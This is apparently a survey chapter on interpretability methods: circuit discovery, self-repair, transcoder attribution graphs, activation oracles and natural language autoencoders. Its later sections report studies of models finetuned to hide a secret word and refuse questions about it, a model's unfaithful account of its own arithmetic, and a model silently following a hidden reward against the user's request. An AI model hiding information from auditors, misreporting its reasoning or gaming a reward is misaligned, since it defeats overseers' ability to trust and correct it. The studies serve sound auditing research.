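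Sorting prompts within a task was harder. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, clustering largely separated the variants. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently separate the circuits better than random grouping. The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants to expect, because it otherwise made too many groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. If the attribution scores misrepresent what the model does on a prompt, the groups will be wrong as well.

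### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

A difference in edges between two circuits is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing only how common the tokens in a prompt are. In their main task, the prompt contains a random sequence of six tokens, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens of the sequence again. The model should produce the sixth. The rule is the same for rare and common tokens. They ran ACDC three times on each of five kinds of input (four bands of token frequency and a mixture) in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

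In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, not from changing the frequency band. Two circuits found on the same band shared only 39% of the edges that appeared in either, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the circuits were specialised. Only 21–27% of the edges found for a band turned up in all three runs, yet the three circuits performed almost equally well.

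They then took the edges that ACDC selected for only one kind of input and added them to the edges common to all five kinds. If the extra edges were specific to rare tokens, they should have helped mainly on rare tokens. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the kind of input they were selected for and by 73 on the others, while random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other inputs was 81–97% of the gain on the original one.

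As a further test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. In a smaller experiment on verb agreement, circuits with different edges also transferred well between bands.

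To check that these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on neuron blocks. The same search then found circuits for the two rules that shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

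The results undermine any argument for separate mechanisms based only on different edges. Rai and colleagues have stronger evidence because their circuits often failed on the other variant's prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing for such failures. The two studies also changed different things. Copying a rare word is the same operation as copying a common one, but retrieving the eighth object in a list may require a different operation from retrieving the first. Evidence from two simple tasks in Pythia models therefore can't show that the box circuits share a mechanism.

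A circuit can also fail to transfer when there is only one mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common tokens, but circuits found on more common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so size can't explain the one-way failures they found. But a search can drop an edge that matters little on one variant and a lot on another. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the 86 in which only one did.

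Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that testing components instead of connections can make an incomplete circuit look good. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, including connections that ACDC had rejected. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the names circuit, where keeping whole heads lowered the score. Neither test always gives the higher score, so researchers need to report which one they used. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing the selected connections themselves and keeping only those that appear in most of several repeated searches.

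### Components that take over when others fail

The backup heads in the names circuit are an example of self-repair, which distorts measurements of how much a removed component contributes. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of the main name movers in GPT-2 small with ones from another prompt, which lowered the logit difference by only 0.14. Doing the same to the backup heads lowered it by 0.74. Ranking the groups by these numbers would make the backups seem more important than the heads they stand in for.

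To keep backup heads from compensating for the removed name movers, the researchers fix some later components at the values they had on the original prompt. If the backup heads are among them, removing the name movers has its full effect. Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so the method averages over many random choices of which components to fix and which heads to remove together. The name movers' effect then rises to 1.16, and the backups' effect falls to 0.60.

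The team built a search method, JuntaLearner, on this idea. It draws sets of heads, measures the effect of removing each set, and makes heads from the more important sets more likely to appear in the next draw. The sets start large and shrink as the search goes on, so early in the search the method often removes a head and its backup together. The search ranks the heads, and a researcher can take a circuit of any size from the ranking.

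Self-repair also means that a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Circuit faithfulness measures sufficiency, because everything outside the circuit is gone. For necessity, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove the circuit and keep the rest:

necessity = (full model − model without the circuit) / (full model − model without any heads)

The earlier circuit had a faithfulness of 0.8, and the full model scored 3.0. If the model scores 0.5 without any heads and 2.0 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (3.0 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.4. All the numbers are invented. The circuit alone can recover most of the score that the heads add, but so can the components outside it.

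High necessity can also be misleading, because removing heads that every task relies on will damage any task. The researchers therefore calculate a net score that subtracts the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest were among the most necessary on four of five tasks, but their net score was negative on three, meaning that removing them harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were supposed to explain.

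The table shows scores averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score covers a range of circuit sizes and gives more weight to small circuits.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr, which learns by ablating everything outside the circuit | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
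| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner performs only slightly better than removing one head at a time, even though it accounts for all the interactions that the simpler method misses. Its advantage grows when the researchers pick the best setting for each task and measure, but choosing settings by their scores favours JuntaLearner. It is also faster on the largest model, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

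Fixing the later components at their original values clearly corrected the ranking of the name movers, but it helped less in the search. Fixing all of them lowered every score for GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only the net score for Qwen. Correcting for self-repair therefore gives a better account of a known group of heads, but it doesn't reliably find a better circuit.

### A circuit with ninety readers

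A component can also look unimportant because many others do the same job. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give a language model a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a sentence without a label. The model has to learn from the prompt what the labels mean. They measure its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

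The same procedure appeared in three models with 3–4 billion parameters, though different heads carry it out in each. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, about 20 "writer" heads record at each label a property of the preceding sentence, such as whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose record matches the new sentence and copy those labels. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of whichever label came last.

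Removing any one reader changes the margin by at most 0.09. Removing 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. Gao and Gao explain this by noting that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Changing the new sentence from one class to the other shifts the margin by about 1.3, and it takes 14 heads to account for half of this shift and 46 for 80%.

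The researchers predicted from this reasoning that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions, from the last few layers, would lower a margin of 0.68 by 0.3–0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero, so the prediction had only weak support.

Their description of the readers also failed on longer prompts. They fitted a formula for how much attention each reader gives to matching labels, using prompts with 12 examples. It predicted attention reasonably well when each class had only one example. On prompts with 18 examples, it overestimated the attention of more than 90% of the readers. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen, about twice the limit they had set for success. The readers divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, so more examples don't increase the total as the formula predicts.

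### Why a score above 1 is a failure

When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the margin rose by 1.39, to nearly three times its normal value. A circuit containing everything except the brakes would therefore score almost 3 on a metric that divides its margin by the full model's. The circuit would behave differently from the model, even though its score might make it look better at the task. The readers favour recent labels, and without the brakes the model prefers whichever label came last. Someone who used this circuit to predict the model's answers would greatly overestimate how much those answers depend on the order of the examples.

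The same applies to the negative name movers in the names circuit. If the aim is to explain the model, a circuit that scores 1.4 is as inaccurate as one that scores 0.6.

Some common summaries of faithfulness nevertheless rise when faithfulness exceeds 1. One is CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CMD, by contrast, is the area between that curve and 1, so it penalises values both above and below 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task from a public benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because the faithfulness of its circuits exceeded 1. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12.

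Errors can still cancel out in CMD because Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over prompts before they calculate faithfulness. If the full model has the same logit difference on every prompt, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.6 on half the prompts and 0.4 on the other half has an overall faithfulness of 1.

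## Circuits traced through a substitute model

The names circuit covers only attention heads. Adding each neuron block as a single unit would explain little, because its neurons do many unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, consider individual neurons a poor unit too, since many are polysemantic, so they build circuits from learned features. They replace the neuron blocks with a more readable substitute, trace the features through it, and test the result on the original model.

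### Imitating a layer instead of rewriting it

A sparse autoencoder identifies features in a layer's activations at one point in the network. Finding out how a feature before a block of neurons affects a feature after it still requires tracing the effect through the block, where each feature's effect depends on the others. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are the strengths of two features. Raising A from 0 to 1 does nothing when B is 0 but raises the output by 1 when B is 1, so no single number describes A's effect on the neuron's output.

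*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed imitating the block instead. A transcoder reads the block's input and predicts its output:

autoencoder: activation → a few active features → the same activation

transcoder: block's input → a few active features → block's output

Each active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the feature's strength, to the predicted output. A later feature's input is a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, so an earlier feature's direct effect on that input is the earlier feature's strength times a fixed number.

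Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the neuron block at their own layer and at every later one. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the lists of feature strengths at each layer, the predicted output of the block at layer l is

ŷ_l = W₁→l a₁ + W₂→l a₂ + … + W_l→l a_l

where W_k→l holds the vectors that features at layer k write to layer l. This shortens the circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps that consisted only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

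The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Training them takes a lot of computing time even for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

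### Building an attribution graph

The researchers build a replacement model by replacing every neuron block with the transcoder's predictions. It is a rough copy, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one. To correct for this on a particular prompt, they record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. They also add an error term at each layer, equal to the block's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.

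The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence that its features describe the computation. If the transcoder predicted only zeros, the error terms would contain the entire output of every block, and the outputs would still match exactly.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between the features is linear. A feature s with strength a_s contributes

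A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

to the input of a later feature t. The weight w_s→t adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, from a "say a capital" feature with strength 2 and weight 1, and from an error term that adds 0.3. All the numbers are invented. The total input is

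4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0.3 = 4.3

If the threshold is 1, the feature is active. The graph also predicts that an intervention reversing the sign of "Texas" would change its contribution from 2 to −2, lowering the total to 0.3 and turning the feature off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, and typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For example, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the researchers put the three features in one group.

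To check the graph, the researchers change a group's features in the original model, often to the negative of their usual strength, and see whether later groups and the output respond as predicted. The check is lenient because attention patterns stay fixed, several features change at once, and the researchers choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. The way the intervention works also guarantees some agreement between features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

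### A state capital in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also shows direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses both routes.

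| Change to the features | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on that route. Swaps that inserted a place other than a US state worked only at a higher strength.

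### Planning a rhyme

In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model writes one token at a time, so it could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected.

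When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words in the middle. They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, which changed the final word's probability only when they did it at the line break. When they inserted the "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

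Inserting a word shows that the model can write towards an ending supplied in advance. Suppressing "rabbit", which the model had activated by itself, provides the evidence that it normally writes this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word, or the model may not have planned.

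### Two accounts of how the model adds

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The last-digit path needs this intermediate feature. A feature that simply adds up contributions from the two numbers can't respond to every pair with a given sum. If f is its input before the threshold, then

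f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't. The model therefore first has to recognise particular pairs of digits, as if it were using a memorised addition table.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It still estimated the sum's size, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the features' labels aren't enough to predict every detail.

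When the model was asked how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same addition features as before, but not this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's account is plausible but apparently not faithful to its computation. A carrying step could still be hidden in the error terms, so the evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence against carrying.

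The pair feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no explicit sums. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a general role in addition.

Arithmetic also allows an unusually thorough check of the labels, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had wrongly concluded from text examples alone that the feature for 6 and 9 detects sums ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable in areas such as refusals, where no such plot is possible.

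### How much of the model the graphs capture

| What Ameisen and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the uncorrected replacement for the 18-layer model has the same most likely next token | 50% |
| Error in predicting the neuron blocks' outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablation | 0.72 |
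| Similarity between an intervention's effects in the corrected replacement and in the original, one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8 |

The 50% comes from a fairly hard test that includes only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The result for interventions is more worrying, because the two models respond similarly one layer after an intervention but differ more and more over later layers. A graph is therefore least reliable for long chains of effects.

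Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those cases describe only a small part of what the model does.

The largest omission is why the model attends to particular earlier words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copies "Sally" from the earlier passage but not why it attends to that passage. Research on induction heads had already explained this case, but the gap matters more for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

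Error terms have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so a path that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, but couldn't tell what had triggered it because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. For example, Haiku has features that indicate it can't answer a question, and other features suppress them when the question is about someone well known. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find the suppressed features.

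Learned features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether the same mechanism operates on another.

### The right output from a different mechanism

A transcoder could predict every output in its training data correctly and still compute those outputs differently from the layer it imitates. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) points out that this problem arose when researchers moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder that rewrites activations in understandable terms at least describes what they contain, but a transcoder is supposed to show how the model computes something.

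His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most of the numbers are usually zero. A transcoder trained on random lists finds the right solution, with separate features for the positive and negative values of each number. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p:

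y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The layer does not treat p specially. The extra feature appears because training rewards the transcoder for using few active features. Handling p correctly takes three features, one for each 1, while memorising it takes only one. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of how often the list is repeated and how strongly training favours sparsity.

For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the sum p · x is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and gives the right output. Now let the first number be 0.9.

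| First three inputs | Layer's output | Memorised feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Each of the layer's three outputs depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder every output depends on all three inputs, so a graph based on the transcoder would show connections that don't exist in the layer.

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, as well as its outputs. In the example, the layer's table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's table has nine ones. The added penalty is the sum of the squared differences,

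‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

which is 6 here. Computing the whole table for a large model would cost too much, so Olah estimates the penalty from the effects of random changes to the input.

The penalty removed the memorised feature in the toy model, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might manipulate its gradients, for example with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable, because superposition would add small effects to the Jacobian that are not part of the mechanism. He presents the work as preliminary, and it doesn't show how often transcoders for real models have this problem.

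Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out the intermediate steps of a calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes a logical formula, they can replace a calculation with several steps by a sum of one-step calculations that still gives the right output.

The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use helps explain this. The penalty on each active feature increases with the combined length of all the vectors that feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while two features that each write one such vector have a total of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when a "Dallas" feature writes both "Texas" and "Austin" than when a separate "Texas" feature writes "Austin".

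The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Haiku's graph could be a real shortcut or a product of this incentive. The evidence for the two-step route is stronger, because the route appeared despite the incentive and the California swap supports it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers only preliminary evidence for real language models, but single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

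### Results with open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace such graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library for tracing them, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides one for training the transcoders. Jin and Harrasse report in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that eight GPUs were enough to train 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B.

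*ADAG* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues that found a very similar two-step route to a state capital in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* also automates the grouping that researchers had done by hand. It clusters the parts of the graph by what drives them and what they affect, and a language model describes each cluster. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead has a language model write four or five variants of the prompt, with the same structure but different names or places, to help identify what each feature responds to.

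Jin and Harrasse also describe a study of how models handle several languages. The team trained four GPT-2 models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. For each transcoder feature, they measured how evenly its activation was spread over the languages. Features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, whatever the share of English. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same pattern in Haiku by comparing the features active on translations of the same paragraph. Both results come from observing features, but Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on them. When they inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced synonyms in French and Chinese.

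Some substitutes reproduce their models much better than the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the model 98.7% of the time. That figure comes from the study's own task prompts, while Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that were easy for the model to predict, so the two figures can't be compared directly. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for 32 neuron blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and replaced all 32 blocks with them, without error terms. On 512 prompts, the resulting images were qualitatively the same as the original model's but not identical.

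A substitute layer may not work in place of the original even if its error is small. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses transcoders to study how a reasoning model differs from its base model, tested its substitute layers by combining them with original ones. The combined models' predictions stayed closer to the original's than those of a model with only substitute layers, which suggests that later substitutes were not just compensating for earlier mistakes. Without a training term meant to make the layers compatible, the activations were still close to the original's, but the combined models' predictions were much worse.

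*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether the substitute is needed. It compares transcoders with several versions of the original neuron blocks in which few neurons are active. The transcoders predicted the blocks' outputs about as well as some of these versions, but substituting transcoders for the blocks changed the model's predictions substantially more than substituting any of the neuron versions. The paper also concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons, but they chose which neurons to keep by setting those below a cutoff to zero. The comparison may therefore depend on how researchers make that choice.

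## Models trained to put activations into words

A neuron description or a feature label describes a single direction. To learn what a model represents at a particular word, a researcher has to find all the features active there and combine their labels, and there may be no feature for the part that matters. Some researchers instead train a language model to take the whole activation vector as input and describe it in ordinary sentences.

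These descriptions are harder to test than neuron descriptions because each one applies only to the activation vector at one position in one text. A neuron description applies to every input, so a simulator can use it to predict the neuron's activation on new text.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, building on a method by Pan and colleagues. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how their oracles work. The target model reads a prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle gets a prompt of its own, with ten placeholder tokens followed by a question. At an early layer, the researcher adds each saved activation h to the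 oracle's activation r at the matching placeholder:

new r = r + s · ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

The strength s is normally 1, so the added vector has the same length as r and only the direction of h matters. For example, if h is (30, 40) and r has length 2, the added vector is (1.2, 1.6). This is the same operation as steering, but the aim here is to get a description of h.

The oracle and the target are usually copies of one model with different sets of added weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with a known answer. The tasks included answering questions about the target's instructions, making yes-or-no classifications and predicting the tokens around the saved activations.

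Researchers test whether an oracle can report something the target never writes by finetuning the target to hint at a secret word without naming it, then asking the oracle for the word. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 words, and the oracles were right on 17–65% of the samples. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer the activations came from. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the target and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

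### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

Oracles answer fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an auditor needs a way to tell which answers to trust. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to get a confidence score.

| Source of the confidence score | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | No useful information on any oracle |
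| Compare the probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful information |
| Take the probability of the tokens in the answer | Well calibrated, but only after rescaling on labelled examples |
| Sample 20 answers and take the share that agree | Best calibrated when the oracle answers in free text |
| Score each of the 20 candidate words directly | Best at separating right answers from wrong ones |

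In one pair of samples where the target's secret word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both its right answer and its wrong one. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Scoring the candidates directly also made every oracle more accurate, more than doubling accuracy in the best case. Torrielli and colleagues explain that, in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer. But direct scoring requires a list that contains the answer, and someone looking for an unknown hidden goal won't have one. Sampling needs no list, although five labelled words were used to tune its randomness. It is unclear whether a setting tuned on secret words would also suit questions about a model's intentions.

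### A word the oracle stops reporting

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle did worse when it was trained on activations from the model under investigation, though an auditor might expect it to do best. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. They then compared how often different oracles could name a copy's hidden word.

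| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, which has no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that were trained only on the word game and gave hints. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

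The word was still present in the activations, since probes could detect it inside the oracle that failed to report it. Experiments that removed the oracle's finetuning from some layers traced the failure to its middle and later layers. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training, whatever the right answer was. If so, an oracle trained on a model could fail to report any trait that the model always has. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

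### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires activations paired with known answers, and nobody has such answers for what a model privately represents. The auditor also has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models:

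activation h → verbaliser → text z → reconstructor → estimated activation ĥ

The verbaliser is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token, which the researchers replace with the activation. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the estimate. Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

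L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where the researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the target, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each, listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce the analysis from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns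 to produce the activation from the analysis. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by regression on the texts the verbaliser writes, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. For the open-model NLAs, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

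The descriptions also became more informative during training. Models that read only the descriptions got better at answering questions with known answers about the activations, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification task for Opus 4.6. Anyone with the original text could probably answer most of these questions, so the results don't show that an auditor needs the verbaliser, only that it learned something about activations.

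The verbaliser and the reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which ordinary-looking sentences carry a meaning people can't see. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

The method takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

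### Turning an edited description into a steering vector

Attribution graphs had suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme in the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the couplet's first line to Claude Opus 4.6 and applied the NLA at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the word.

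To test whether this was related to the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and they used the difference between the vectors to steer the model only at the line break.

Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

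The added vector might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit doesn't include the answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The researchers warn that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

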